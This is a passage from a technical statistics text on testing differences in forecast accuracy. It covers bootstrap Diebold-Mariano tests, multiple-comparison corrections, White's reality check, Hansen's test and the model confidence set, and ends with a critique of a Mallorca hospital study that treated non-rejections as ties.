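| Forecast errors | 50 forecasts | 100 forecasts | 200 forecasts |
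|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, persistence 0.5 | 8% / 19% | 10% / 16% | 9% / 11% |
| Equal accuracy, persistence 0.8 | 10% / 32% | 9% / 24% | 9% / 19% |
| MSE ratio 1.74, persistence 0.8 for both | 20% / 47% | 32% / 54% | 53% / 70% |
| MSE ratio 2.53, persistence 0.8 and 0.5 | 30% / 64% | 64% / 87% | 93% / 98% |

The bootstrap test's size is close to 10% throughout, while the ordinary test rejects up to 32% of true null hypotheses. Part of the ordinary test's apparent advantage in power comes from this over-rejection. Short samples contain little information, so with 50 forecasts the bootstrap test detects a 74% higher mean squared error only 20% of the time. Raising the correlation between the shocks to 0.75 increases its power to 32%.

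These simulations favour the sieve because the simulated errors come from the kind of process the sieve fits. Vávra also tried shocks with somewhat fatter tails and found similar results, but did not test nonlinear errors or changing volatility.

Bootstrap critical values make less difference when data are plentiful. In *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026), the DM test had 74–84% power at sample sizes where a test with a known variance would have had 80%. A bootstrap test that divides by each sample's standard error had 68–88% power.

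### Professional forecasters against an autoregression

Vávra used both tests to compare forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters with those from an autoregression, for seven variables one to four quarters ahead (28 cases). For 1983–2012, the difference in accuracy was significant at the 10% level in 15 cases under the ordinary test and 8 under the bootstrap test. For 1991–2012, the numbers were 11 and 4.

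Unemployment was the only variable for which the professionals were significantly better at all four horizons in the longer period, with bootstrap p-values from 0.019 to 0.064. In the shorter period, the p-value at the three-quarter horizon was 0.101, just above the cut-off. Vávra suggests that unemployment rises and falls differently over the business cycle, which experienced forecasters may anticipate but a linear autoregression cannot. The results for housing starts changed most. In the longer period, the difference was significant at every horizon under the ordinary test, but only for the next quarter under the bootstrap test.

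The non-rejections don't show that an autoregression is as good as the professionals for the other six variables. Power was low in simulations with 100 forecasts, and the longer period has only about 120 quarters.

Demetrescu, Hanck and Kruse (2021) found stronger evidence for the professionals using a different bootstrap. Their paper, *Robust Inference under Time-Varying Volatility*, studied forecasts of output growth and inflation from 1969 to 2017. Economic volatility fell sharply in the 1980s, and a sieve bootstrap that draws residuals from the whole sample would mix turbulent and calm periods, so they used a wild bootstrap. It keeps each period in its place and multiplies its deviation from the mean by a random number that averages zero, so turbulent periods stay turbulent in every sample.

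Compared with the standard critical values, Demetrescu, Hanck and Kruse's bootstrap tests gave more evidence that the professionals were better, whereas Vávra's gave less. The different sample periods help explain this. Demetrescu, Hanck and Kruse also found that the professionals' advantage was largest early on and had mostly disappeared by the mid-1980s. Vávra's data start in 1983, so they miss most of the period when the professionals were clearly ahead.

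### Ashley's two-stage bootstrap for short samples

With only 20 forecasts, the bootstrap p-value is uncertain because the method treats the 20 observed errors as if they represented every error that could occur. *A New Technique for Postsample Model Selection and Validation* (Ashley, 1997) measures this uncertainty with a second stage of resampling.

The first stage fits a joint autoregression to the two series of errors, as Vávra's test does, and generates 100 "starting samples" from it. The second stage fits a separate autoregression to each starting sample and generates 2,000 further samples from it. For each of these, Ashley computes the ratio of the two mean squared errors and divides it by the true ratio for the autoregression that generated the sample. The division imposes the null hypothesis, and leaving it out would greatly exaggerate the uncertainty. Comparing the ratio in the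 original data with each set of 2,000 gives 100 p-values. Ashley reports their median and the range of the middle 50.

The observed ratio is the same in all 100 comparisons, and only the estimate of what chance would produce changes. The procedure is therefore quite different from repeating a test on uncentred bootstrap samples and counting the p-values.

If the method works, the middle range should contain the correct p-value half the time. In simulations at the 5% level with squared errors and nearly normal shocks, it did so 9% of the time with 5 forecasts, 41% with 10, 46% with 20 and 50% with 40. Ashley concludes that 20 forecasts are enough. However, the rate with 20 forecasts fell to 24% when the autoregression omitted a necessary term. Adding an unnecessary term did little harm.

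Ashley applied the two-stage bootstrap to a 1980 study of US advertising. In that study, including past consumer spending reduced the mean squared error of advertising forecasts by 26% over 20 quarters, and the original test gave a p-value of 0.09. The DM test gave 0.28. The bootstrap gave a median p-value of 0.24, with a middle range of 0.18 to 0.27, so the evidence was weaker than the study had suggested. The reduction in error would have had to be about 42% for the middle range to reach 0.05.

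The bootstrap and the DM test agree closely when there is more data and the errors are uncorrelated. Ashley's 2003 paper includes forecasts of US stock prices over 96 quarters. A time-series model's mean squared error was 8% lower than that of a constant growth rate, and both tests gave a p-value of 0.22. It was 16% lower than that of a no-change forecast, with p-values of 0.08 for the bootstrap and 0.06 for the DM test. Ashley estimates that a 20% reduction in mean squared error typically requires more than 100 forecasts to be significant at the 5% level.

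The same paper shows how much a single period can matter. The errors of two models of US wheat consumption had a correlation of 0.99 over 16 quarters, and one model's mean squared error was 19% lower. Both models made an exceptionally large error in the third quarter of 1996. With that quarter included, the middle range of the bootstrap p-values was 0.003 to 0.03, which looks like strong evidence. Without it, the mean squared error was still 15% lower, but the median p-value was 0.08 and the middle range was 0.03 to 0.14.

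## Correcting for many comparisons

Most forecasting studies compare more than two models, and each extra comparison adds another chance of finding a difference that isn't there. The Mallorca study, for example, had 243 hypotheses. If 243 null hypotheses are all true and the tests are independent, testing each at the 5% level produces about 12 false rejections on average (0.05 × 243 = 12.15), and usually between 6 and 19. The chance of getting none is about 4 in a million.

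Tests that share models and days are not independent. The average number of false rejections is still 12, but they tend to occur together. If a model was lucky in one sample, that luck alone can make it appear to beat a dozen rivals at once.

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, compares the problem to a newsletter scam. The sender tells half the recipients that the stock market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then writes again only to those who got the correct prediction. If the sender starts with 25,600 people and repeats this each week, 100 of them will have received eight correct predictions in a row and might pay for the ninth.

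### Two error rates and three corrections

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection among all the tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of rejections that are false, counting the share as zero when there are no rejections. Suppose that 43 of the 243 pairs really differ and the tests detect all of them, while the other 200 pairs produce 10 false rejections. At least one false rejection is almost certain, so the family-wise error rate is close to 100%. But only 10 of the 53 rejections are false, so the false discovery rate is about 19%.

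White considers the choice between strict control and control of an average error rate partly a matter of taste, but prefers strict control when the aim is to pick one model and use it. A researcher only drawing up a shortlist for further testing can tolerate a few false discoveries.

Three common corrections start from the ordinary p-values of $m$ tests and a level $\alpha$, usually 0.05:

- **Bonferroni** rejects every null hypothesis with a p-value of at most $\alpha/m$.
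- **Holm** sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large.
- **Benjamini-Hochberg** also sorts the p-values. It finds the last one, at rank $i$, that is at most $i\alpha/m$, and rejects that null hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values.

Bonferroni and Holm limit the family-wise error rate, and Benjamini-Hochberg limits the false discovery rate. This table applies all three methods to five p-values at the 5% level.

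| p-value | No correction | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | Reject | 0.010, reject | 0.010, reject | 0.010, reject |
| 0.011 | Reject | 0.010, keep | 0.0125, reject | 0.020, reject |
| 0.020 | Reject | 0.010, keep | 0.0167, keep | 0.030, reject |
| 0.045 | Reject | 0.010, keep | Already stopped | 0.040, keep |
| 0.300 | Keep | 0.010, keep | Already stopped | 0.050, keep |

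Holm never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni and gives the same protection, so the main reason to prefer Bonferroni is simplicity. Both work under any dependence between the tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, which tests on all pairs of models may not satisfy. A stricter version allows any dependence by dividing the thresholds by $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1m$. This sum is about 2.3 for five tests, which would leave only the smallest p-value significant here, and about 6.1 for 243.

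### Why corrections produce more ties

All of these corrections limit false claims that forecasts differ. If a researcher treats non-rejections as ties, however, the corrections make false ties more common, because they require stronger evidence to reject equal accuracy.

A Bonferroni correction for 243 tests lowers the significance level for each test from 0.05 to about 0.0002 and raises the two-sided threshold for the DM statistic from 1.96 to about 3.71. This table shows how many of the 243 pairs the researcher would call equal, on average, if the true difference in every pair were the same number of standard errors.

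| True difference, in standard errors | Called equal at 1.96 | Called equal at 3.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 231 | 243 |
| 2 | 118 | 232 |
| 3 | 36 | 185 |
| 4 | 5 | 94 |

In the last three rows, the forecasts in every pair differ in accuracy, so every tie is a mistake. With a true difference of three standard errors, the correction raises the number of mistakes from 36 to 185.

The verdict on a pair of forecasts can also change with the number of other tests in the family. In the version of the inflation example with a standard error of 0.04, the DM statistic was −3.0, which is significant in a single test. Under Bonferroni, it stays significant in a family of up to 18 tests. Adding a nineteenth test, even one on unrelated forecasts, would make the difference between the survey and bond forecasts insignificant, and the pair would be called a "tie".

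Two details make this worse. The threshold of 3.71 comes from the normal distribution, and distributions that allow for a noisy variance estimate have much fatter tails that far out. For a year of daily data, the periodogram method with seven cycles uses a t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom, which raises the Bonferroni threshold to about 5.0. The smallest possible bootstrap p-value from 999 samples is 0.001, so a Bonferroni correction over 243 tests could never reject anything, however different the forecasts. Rejection would require at least 4,859 samples per test.

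A correction for many comparisons is appropriate in a study that reports differences. But it makes the threshold for significance stricter, so the tests miss more real differences, and these are the mistakes to worry about in a study that reports ties.

### Non-rejection is not transitive

If models A and B have the same expected loss, and so do B and C, then A and C must too. Non-rejections don't follow this rule. Suppose A, B and C have mean losses of 10.0, 10.4 and 10.8, and the standard error of each difference is 0.25. A and B differ by 1.6 standard errors, as do B and C, but A and C differ by 3.2, so a two-sided 5% test with normal critical values rejects equal accuracy only for A and C.

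| Pair | Difference | DM statistic | p-value | Result at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.11 | Not rejected |
| B and C | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.11 | Not rejected |
| A and C | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.001 | Rejected |

A researcher who reads non-rejections as equality would have to say that A equals B, B equals C, and A does not equal C. If A and C really differ, at least one of the two claims of equality is false, and we can't tell which from the tests. The test results themselves don't contradict each other. The data are compatible with A and B being equal, and with B and C being equal, but not with both at once.

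A longer chain of models would make the problem more obvious. With ten models, each 0.4 worse than the one before, every neighbouring pair would pass as equal, while the first and last would differ by more than 14 standard errors. Repeatedly replacing a model with one that "ties" with it could therefore lead to a much worse model without any single replacement showing a significant loss of accuracy.

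A Bonferroni correction for 243 tests would remove the inconsistency between A, B and C, because the test statistic for A and C, 3.2, is below the corrected critical value of 3.71. All three would then count as equally accurate, although the best estimate of the gap between A and C would still be 0.8.

### White's reality check

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when the models are similar, because it allows for the worst possible dependence between the tests. Joint procedures estimate the dependence from the data by resampling the same periods for every model.

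White's reality check compares many models with one benchmark. Let $d_{k,t}$ be the benchmark's loss minus the loss of model $k$ in period $t$, so a positive value favours the model. The null hypothesis is that no model has a lower expected loss than the benchmark:

$$\max_k E(d_{k,t})\le 0$$

The procedure has five steps:

1. Calculate each model's mean advantage $\bar d_k$ over the $T$ periods, and record the largest value of $\sqrt T\,\bar d_k$.
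2. Draw a bootstrap sample of periods, in blocks if necessary, and use those periods for every model.
3. Calculate each model's mean advantage in that sample and subtract its original mean $\bar d_k$.
4. Multiply by $\sqrt T$ and record the largest value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. The p-value is the share of samples whose largest value is at least the one in step 1.

The subtraction in step 3 imposes the null hypothesis that every model is exactly as good as the benchmark. The maximum in step 4 accounts for the search across many models, because it shows how much better than the benchmark the best of them would look by luck alone.

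White applied the method to daily returns on the S&P 500 index of US shares. Each model was a regression on three indicators of the kind that traders calculate from past prices. There were 29 indicators to choose from, which gave 3,654 models. The benchmark always forecast the average past return, and the evaluation covered 758 trading days from 1991 to 1994.

| Criterion | Best of 3,654 models | Benchmark | p-value ignoring the search | Reality check p-value |
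|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 0.006373 | 0.006410 | 0.107 | 0.367 |
| Correct direction of the market | 54.7% | 50.8% | 0.0036 | 0.204 |

The best model for direction has a p-value of 0.0036, which is unremarkable after accounting for the search over 3,654 models. If all of them were useless, about 13 would be expected to have a p-value that low. Someone who saw only the best model would think the evidence very strong.

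The example also shows how much less conservative a joint procedure can be than Bonferroni. Multiplying 0.0036 by 3,654 gives 13, so the Bonferroni p-value is capped at 1, compared with 0.204 for the reality check. Many of the models share indicators and make similar forecasts, so by a rough calculation they provided about as many chances of a lucky result as 63 independent models would.

The reality check p-value of 0.204 does not show that the indicators are useless. The null hypothesis also includes the case where every model is worse than the benchmark, so failing to reject it does not even imply equal accuracy. White adds that early simulations typically found the test conservative, meaning it rejects less often than its nominal level allows, which makes a non-rejection even less informative.

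### Hansen's test of superior predictive ability

White noted that rescaling the statistics and centring them differently might improve the test, and left both for later research. Peter Hansen's test of superior predictive ability (2005) makes both changes and keeps White's null hypothesis, that no model has a lower expected loss than the benchmark.

The rescaling divides each model's mean advantage by its standard error. Without it, a model with very erratic losses can dominate the maximum in the bootstrap samples and hide another model's small but reliable advantage.

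The change in centring reduces the influence of poor models. The reality check calculates its p-value as if every model, however poor, were as accurate as the benchmark, so adding poor models can raise the p-value. Hansen's test leaves a model uncentred if it is worse than the benchmark by more than $\sqrt{2\ln\ln T}$ standard errors, which is 1.88 for a year of daily data. The model then stays poor in the bootstrap samples and rarely affects the maximum.

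This table shows the effect in one bootstrap sample from a year of daily data. All three models have a standard error of 0.15, so the rescaling makes no difference and the table leaves it out, along with the factor $\sqrt T$.

| Advantage over the benchmark | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.40 | 0.25 |
| Bootstrap sample, before centring | 0.22 | 0.20 | −0.12 | |
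| Centred for the reality check | 0.12 | −0.05 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Centred for Hansen's test | 0.12 | −0.05 | −0.12 | 0.12 |

Model 3 is 2.7 standard errors worse than the benchmark. In the reality check, its centred value of 0.28 in this bootstrap sample exceeds the observed maximum of 0.25, so the sample adds to the p-value and weakens the evidence for model 2. Hansen's test does not count the sample towards its p-value. Leaving out such samples usually gives Hansen's test more power, especially when the comparison includes many poor models.

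A rejection shows that at least one model beats the benchmark, but it doesn't identify all the models that do. Romano and Wolf (2005) extended the reality check to find them by testing in steps. If Hansen's test does not reject, the benchmark may be the best model or tied for best, or there may be too little data to show that another model is better.

### The model confidence set

Often a researcher has no natural benchmark and wants to know which model is best. *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) proposes reporting a set of models that contains the best one with a chosen probability, just as a confidence interval contains the true value of a number. If several models tie for the lowest expected loss, the set should contain all of them.

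The procedure starts with every model in the set $M$ and tests the null hypothesis that they all have the same expected loss:

$$E(d_{ij,t})=0\quad\text{for all } i,j \text{ in } M$$

Here $d_{ij,t}$ is the loss of model $i$ minus the loss of model $j$. The steps are:

1. Calculate the DM statistic for every pair of models in the set, and take the largest absolute value.
2. Use a centred bootstrap to find how large this maximum would be if all the models were equally accurate.
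3. If the test does not reject, stop. The remaining models are the model confidence set.
4. If it rejects, remove the model with the worst DM statistic against any rival, and return to step 1.

For models A, B and C, the largest of the three DM statistics exceeds 2.34 only 5% of the time if the statistics are approximately normal and the models are equally accurate. The observed maximum is 3.2, between A and C, so the procedure removes C, even though C does not differ significantly from B. The statistic for A and B is 1.6, below the threshold of 1.96 for a single pair, so the procedure stops with both models in the set.

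Repeated testing usually increases the chance of a false rejection, but here the stopping rule prevents that. With enough data, the procedure removes all the inferior models before any of the best. It then tests a true null hypothesis for the first time, and removes one of the best models only if it wrongly rejects that hypothesis, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Each model also gets its own p-value, the largest from any test up to and including the one that would remove it. Suppose the first three tests have p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.02. The third model removed has a p-value of 0.04, not 0.02, because a researcher using a level of 0.03 would have stopped at the second test and kept that model. The last model left always has a p-value of 1, which is not the probability that it is the best.

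The test in step 1 has to fit the removal rule in step 4, because some tests can show that the models are not all equal without showing which one is worse. *Corrigendum to “The Model Confidence Set”* (Hansen, Nason and Lunde, 2014) reports that a programming error caused this kind of mismatch in the original paper, affecting some of its simulations and an application to US inflation. The program tested whether one model was unusually good compared with the average, then removed the one that looked worst. The corrigendum recommends the version described above, based on the largest pairwise statistic, because the main alternative produces larger sets.

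### Why staying in the set is not proof of equality

Bernardi and Catania, in *The Model Confidence Set package for R*, describe the result as a set of "superior" models for which the test does not reject equal predictive ability. The procedure only limits the risk of discarding the best model, a risk that a researcher could eliminate by keeping every model. It does not guarantee that the surviving models are all superior or all equal, though the description could easily be read that way.

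How many models survive depends heavily on the amount of data, even when the differences in accuracy are the same. Suppose the mean losses of A, B and C stay at 10.0, 10.4 and 10.8. With a quarter as many periods, the standard errors would double to 0.50, the largest statistic would be 1.6, and all three models would stay. With four times as many periods, the standard errors would halve to 0.125 and only A would stay.

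Hansen and colleagues regard this as a strength, because a large set indicates that the data cannot separate good models from bad ones. They say that such a set may contain several inferior models. A large set is therefore not evidence that all its models forecast equally well.

Their second application, which the programming error did not affect, produced a large set of this kind. It compared 25 regressions for the US central bank's interest rate from 1979 to 2006, judged by how well they fit the data rather than by forecasts. Most of them related the interest rate to inflation and a measure of economic activity, such as unemployment. The procedure removed the regressions that left out the previous interest rate but could not reduce the list much further. A regression on the previous interest rate alone survived alongside others that added inflation and economic activity. Its survival does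 not show that the central bank ignored inflation, and under one of the criteria the procedure often removed regressions that left inflation out. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the sample contained too little information to separate the models.

### Which procedure to use

For comparisons with a single benchmark, Hansen's test of superior predictive ability is usually the best choice, or Romano and Wolf's method if the researcher wants to know which models beat the benchmark. With only a handful of models, Holm's correction of the DM p-values is simpler and loses little. The researcher has to define the benchmark precisely and choose it without looking at the evaluation data. Hansen and colleagues traced a disagreement about US inflation to how the benchmark was defined. Stock and Watson had found that economic models beat a "no-change" forecast, while Atkeson and Ohanian had found that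 they rarely did. Stock and Watson's benchmark repeated the last month's inflation, and Atkeson and Ohanian's repeated the past year's. In the more recent part of the data, the yearly version had a lower mean squared error than every other forecast.

When all pairs of models are compared, the distribution of the largest pairwise statistic gives a single threshold for every comparison, along with intervals that all hold at once with 95% confidence. For A, B and C the threshold is 2.34, so the intervals extend 0.585 on each side of the observed difference. The interval for C runs from 0.21 to 1.39 worse than A, and the interval for B runs from 0.19 better than A to 0.99 worse. These intervals are more useful than a table of rejections because they show how large a difference could still exist between models that appear tied. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is suitable when the aim is only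 to find pairs worth a closer look.

The model confidence set is the natural choice for finding the best model. It can also test a benchmark, since a benchmark outside the set is significantly worse than some other model. An alternative is to run Hansen's test with each of the $m$ models as the benchmark in turn, at a level of $\alpha/m$, and keep the models it does not reject. Hansen and colleagues advise against this because the small level greatly reduces the test's power, so it would keep more of the inferior models.

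None of these procedures can account for models left out of the calculation. A researcher who tries 200 models and tests only the best ten will get p-values that are too small. The search may also extend beyond one study. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* counts 28 papers applying deep learning to that problem in about five years, most of them claiming state-of-the-art accuracy. The papers used different data sets and comparison models, so nobody can correct for the whole search. When researchers share a data set, White's method lets them continue each other's searches. A second researcher needs the data, the benchmark, the list of resampled periods, and the largest test statistic found so far in the original data and in each bootstrap sample, but not the earlier models or their forecasts.

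## Repeating the test on every bootstrap sample and counting the non-rejections

The bootstrap methods described so far combine all the samples into one p-value or one interval. In their study of emergency department visits in Mallorca, Crisafulli and colleagues instead ran a complete DM test on each of 1,000 bootstrap samples, which gave 1,000 p-values for every pair of models. If more than 75% of the tests did not reject, they called the two models equally accurate. The DM statistic of the original data almost entirely determines this share of non-rejections, and a pair of models can pass the 75% rule despite strong evidence that their accuracy differs.

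### The Mallorca study

The data come from Son Espases in Palma, the largest public hospital in the Balearic Islands. Mallorca's population roughly doubles in summer, so one aim was to find out whether tourist numbers help predict how many patients arrive. Without the pandemic months, the data contain 634,357 visits. Crisafulli and colleagues trained their models on visits up to February 2018, tuned them on the following year, and tested them on the year from 1 March 2019 to 29 February 2020. (The leap day makes this 366 days, but the study gives 365.)

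Three of the six series to forecast are the numbers of patients in the morning, afternoon and night shifts. The other three are the daily numbers of patients in age groups with a low, medium or high risk of being admitted to a hospital bed.

The study compares random forests, neural networks and support vector regression, a method that ignores small errors when fitting. Each has four versions: with all inputs, without weather forecasts, without tourist numbers, and without either. Unlike these models, SARIMA, a seasonal time-series model, uses recent patient numbers. The study tests its forecasts 1, 7, 14 and 28 days ahead.

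For each bootstrap sample, Crisafulli and colleagues drew 365 single days from the test year, independently and with replacement. The DM tests used SMAPE as the loss and a Bonferroni correction for 243 hypotheses, so a test rejected only if its statistic was more than 3.71 from zero.

The number 243 seems to cover only half of the tests. The appendix lists 240 comparisons for the shifts and another 240 for the risk groups. One pair of forests appears in two of the study's diagrams, and counting it twice for each shift gives 243. Correcting for all 480 comparisons would raise the threshold to 3.88.

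### The 75% rule and the reasons for it

Crisafulli and colleagues argue that the Bonferroni correction gives "strong control of false positives within each sample". The 75% requirement is then an additional check that a significant result does not depend on one sample's peculiarities. They did not want to require rejection in nearly every sample, because the DM test lacks the power for that with a year of data.

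These are reasons for caution before claiming a difference, and one sentence in the study does describe the requirement as a test for a difference, with the null hypothesis "rejected in at least 75% of resamples". But the rule the study applies counts non-rejections and uses them to claim equality. The two versions conflict when the test rejects in between 25% and 75% of the samples, because the two forecasts are then not equal under the applied rule but also not different under the quoted sentence.

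A third version of the criterion, in the caption of the main results table, counts models as equally accurate if at least 90% of the samples produce no rejection. Crisafulli and colleagues kept both percentages and the sentence about rejections when *PLOS ONE* published the study on 13 March 2026.

### What the share of non-rejections measures

Suppose the original data have a mean loss differential $\bar d$ with a standard error $s$, so the DM statistic is $t=\bar d/s$. Nobody has centred the data, so the means of the bootstrap samples vary around $\bar d$, and their standard deviation is about $s$. With 365 days, each sample's own standard error is also close to $s$. Dividing by it gives a resampled DM statistic of approximately

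$$t^*=t+z$$

where $z$ is a standard normal random number. The resampled statistics therefore vary around the original one with a variance of 1.

A test with threshold $c$ does not reject when $t^*$ lies between $-c$ and $c$. If $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $x$, the share of non-rejections is approximately

$$\text{share}=\Phi(c-t)-\Phi(-c-t)$$

The threshold is fixed, so the share depends on the data only through the original statistic $t$. This table shows the share for several values of $t$.

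| DM statistic in the original data | 0 | 1 | 1.96 | 3 | 3.71 | 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary p-value | 1 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 |
| Share of non-rejections, $c=1.96$ | 95% | 83% | 50% | 15% | 4% | 1% |
| Share of non-rejections, $c=3.71$ | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 96% | 76% | 50% | 22% |

When the original statistic is exactly at the rejection threshold, the test rejects on half of the bootstrap samples. A rule that calls two models equal when more than 50% of the samples give no rejection therefore gives the same answer as a single test on the original data. Requiring 75% or 90% instead only moves the threshold of that test, as the next table shows.

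| Rule | Equivalent threshold for $\lvert t\rvert$ with $c=1.96$ | Equivalent threshold for $\lvert t\rvert$ with $c=3.71$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal if over 75% do not reject | 1.28 (p = 0.20) | 3.04 (p = 0.002) |
| Equal if at least 90% do not reject | 0.65 (p = 0.52) | 2.43 (p = 0.015) |
| Different only if at least 75% reject | 2.63 (p = 0.008) | 4.39 (p = 0.00001) |

With ordinary 5% tests, the 75% rule would be fairly demanding, because only pairs with a p-value above 0.20 would count as equal. With the Bonferroni correction, even pairs with an ordinary p-value of 0.003 count as equal.

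Drawing more samples would only give a more precise measure of the same $t$. With 1,000 samples, a share of 81% already has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points.

The share of non-rejections also doesn't measure the size of the difference in accuracy. In the afternoon shift, support vector regression has a SMAPE of 13.33 with all inputs and 13.44 without weather forecasts. The gap is only 0.11, but the test rejects equal accuracy in 96.5% of the samples, presumably because the two sets of forecasts are so similar that their loss differential hardly varies. In the night shift, SARIMA forecasts made 28 days ahead have a SMAPE of 13.58, and a random forest without weather or tourist data has 11.90. This gap is about 15 times as large, yet the two count as equally accurate because the test does not reject in 80.9% of the samples.

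### Tests on bootstrap samples reject too many true null hypotheses

The rule treats many real differences as ties, but each DM test on a bootstrap sample rejects too often when the two forecasts are equally accurate. *Pitfalls of hypothesis tests and model selection on bootstrap samples* (Janitza, Binder and Boulesteix, 2016) explains why, using the Z-test, a test of a mean with a known variance. The DM test behaves almost identically in large samples.

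The cause is that sampling noise enters twice. Even if the null hypothesis is true, the original statistic is not exactly zero but varies around it with a variance of 1. The resampled statistic then varies around the original one with a variance of 1. Over many data sets its total variance is 2, while the test's critical values assume 1. The chance of a false rejection is therefore

$$2\left(1-\Phi\left(\frac{c}{\sqrt2}\right)\right)$$

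For $c=1.96$, the test rejects 17% of true null hypotheses instead of 5%. A nominal 10% test rejects 24%, and a nominal 1% test rejects 7%.

In a technical report with the same title, Janitza, Binder and Boulesteix (2014) confirmed this by simulation. They generated 500,000 data sets of 1,000 observations, drew one bootstrap sample from each, and computed the test statistic for each data set and its bootstrap sample. The statistic's variance was 1.0009 across the original data sets and 2.0011 across the bootstrap samples.

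The 2016 paper shows the effect with real data from a US health survey of 1,914 people. Janitza and colleagues tested whether each of 28 variables, such as age, income and smoking history, was associated with a blood marker of inflammation. They removed any real association by shuffling the marker values among the people, and repeated this 1,000 times. On average, 1.36 of the 28 tests were significant at the 5% level in the shuffled data, close to the expected 1.4. In bootstrap samples from the shuffled data, the average was 6.12, or 22% of the tests. This is more than the 17% for a Z-test because the inflation is worse for variables with many categories.

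With the unshuffled data, the bootstrap made little difference to the number of significant variables, which was 17 in the original data and averaged 18.4 in the bootstrap samples. Most of the clear associations stayed clear, so the extra noise mainly affected the results for variables with little or no association.

Stricter significance levels inflate the false rejection rate by a larger factor. At the Mallorca threshold of 3.71, the chance of a false rejection in a bootstrap sample is 0.87%, about 42 times the intended 0.02%. If all 243 null hypotheses were true, each bootstrap sample would produce 2.1 false rejections on average, whereas the Bonferroni correction is meant to allow 0.05. The correction therefore does not control false positives within each sample, as the study relies on it to do.

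The 75% rule undoes some of this because it gives each pair one result for all 1,000 samples. A pair counts as different only if the original statistic is more than 3.04 from zero, which happens for 0.24% of equally accurate pairs. Over 243 such pairs, the rule would still produce 0.58 false differences on average, more than ten times as many as a Bonferroni correction on the original data. The rule is therefore too lenient for limiting false differences, and it rejects equal accuracy far too rarely to support claims of ties.

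Janitza and colleagues also tried subsampling, drawing 63.2% of the observations without replacement. This is the average proportion of distinct observations in a bootstrap sample. In the shuffled data, 1.40 tests were significant on average, so the excess of false rejections disappeared. In the unshuffled data, the number of significant tests fell from 17 to 14.7, because smaller samples give less power.

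Subsampling would give the individual tests the right size, but the 75% rule would then count even larger differences as ties. Drawing 63.2% of the days multiplies the original statistic by $\sqrt{0.632}=0.795$ on average, and the resampled statistics vary around that value with a variance of only 0.368. At the threshold of 3.71, pairs with an original statistic of up to 4.15 would therefore pass as equal.

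### Recovering the DM statistics of two pairs

Crisafulli and colleagues report the share of non-rejections for every pair, but not the DM statistic of the original data. We can recover it approximately by solving the formula for $t$. For the SARIMA forecasts and the forest in the night shift, the share is 0.809. A standard normal variable is below 0.87 with that probability, so $3.71-t=0.87$ and $t=2.84$.

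The second pair shows the effect of tourist data in the afternoon shift. Both models are random forests without weather forecasts, but only one uses tourist numbers. The SMAPEs and shares in this table come from the study, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| | SARIMA 28 days ahead and forest without weather or tourist data, night | Forests without and with tourist data, both without weather, afternoon |
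|---|---|---|
| SMAPEs | 13.58 and 11.90 | 10.79 and 10.29 |
| Share of non-rejections | 0.809 | 0.893 |
| Implied DM statistic | 2.84 | 2.47 |
| Implied p-value | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| Implied standard error of the gap | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Implied 95% interval for the gap | 0.5 to 2.8 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

Both pairs pass the 75% rule, but a single 5% test would reject equality for both. Because the study used only 1,000 samples, each implied statistic is uncertain by about ±0.1. Correlation over time is a larger source of uncertainty. The implied statistics don't account for it, so they may be too far from zero, especially for SARIMA forecasts made 28 days ahead.

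These calculations assume that the tests used the Bonferroni threshold. We can check this against the reported standard deviations of each model's SMAPE across the bootstrap samples, 0.59 for SARIMA and 0.48 for the forest. If the two SMAPEs were uncorrelated, their difference would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.59^2+0.48^2}=0.76$. The implied standard error of 0.59 is lower and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4, which is plausible for two models scored on the same days.

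If the tests had used the uncorrected threshold of 1.96, a share of 0.809 would imply a DM statistic of 1.08 and a standard error of 1.55. A standard error that large is impossible, because the standard deviation of a gap cannot exceed the sum of the two standard deviations, which is 1.07. The tests must therefore have used a much higher threshold. This check cannot show whether it was 3.71 or 3.88, the threshold for all 480 comparisons. Using 3.88 would raise the implied statistic to 3.01.

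The second pair supports the same conclusion. At the corrected threshold, the implied correlation between the two forests' SMAPEs is 0.90, as expected for models that differ in a single input. At a threshold of 1.96, the correlation would have to be about −0.2.

The choice between 75% and 90% also affects the study's conclusions. Crisafulli and colleagues report that SARIMA at 28 days is as accurate as both of their preferred forests for every shift and risk group. Under the 90% rule, this fails in two of the twelve comparisons. For the night shift, the forest without weather or tourist data appears more accurate than SARIMA. For the medium-risk group, SARIMA appears more accurate, with a SMAPE of 9.67 against 10.81 for the same forest. The share for that group is 0.789, which implies a DM statistic of 2.91.

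### A difference that the study calls both equal and significant

Crisafulli and colleagues conclude that tourist data significantly improve forecasts for the afternoon shift and the high-risk group. They also write that the difference in SMAPE between the forests with and without tourist data, both without weather, is statistically significant. But their own table gives these shares of non-rejections for that pair:

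| Morning | Afternoon | Night | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.959 | 0.893 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.959 |

All six shares are above 0.75, so by the study's rule the two forests are equally accurate in every case. Even under the 90% rule, only the afternoon shift would be below the threshold. The share is 0.959 for both the morning shift and the high-risk group, yet the study concludes that tourist data can be left out in the morning but significantly improve accuracy for high-risk patients.

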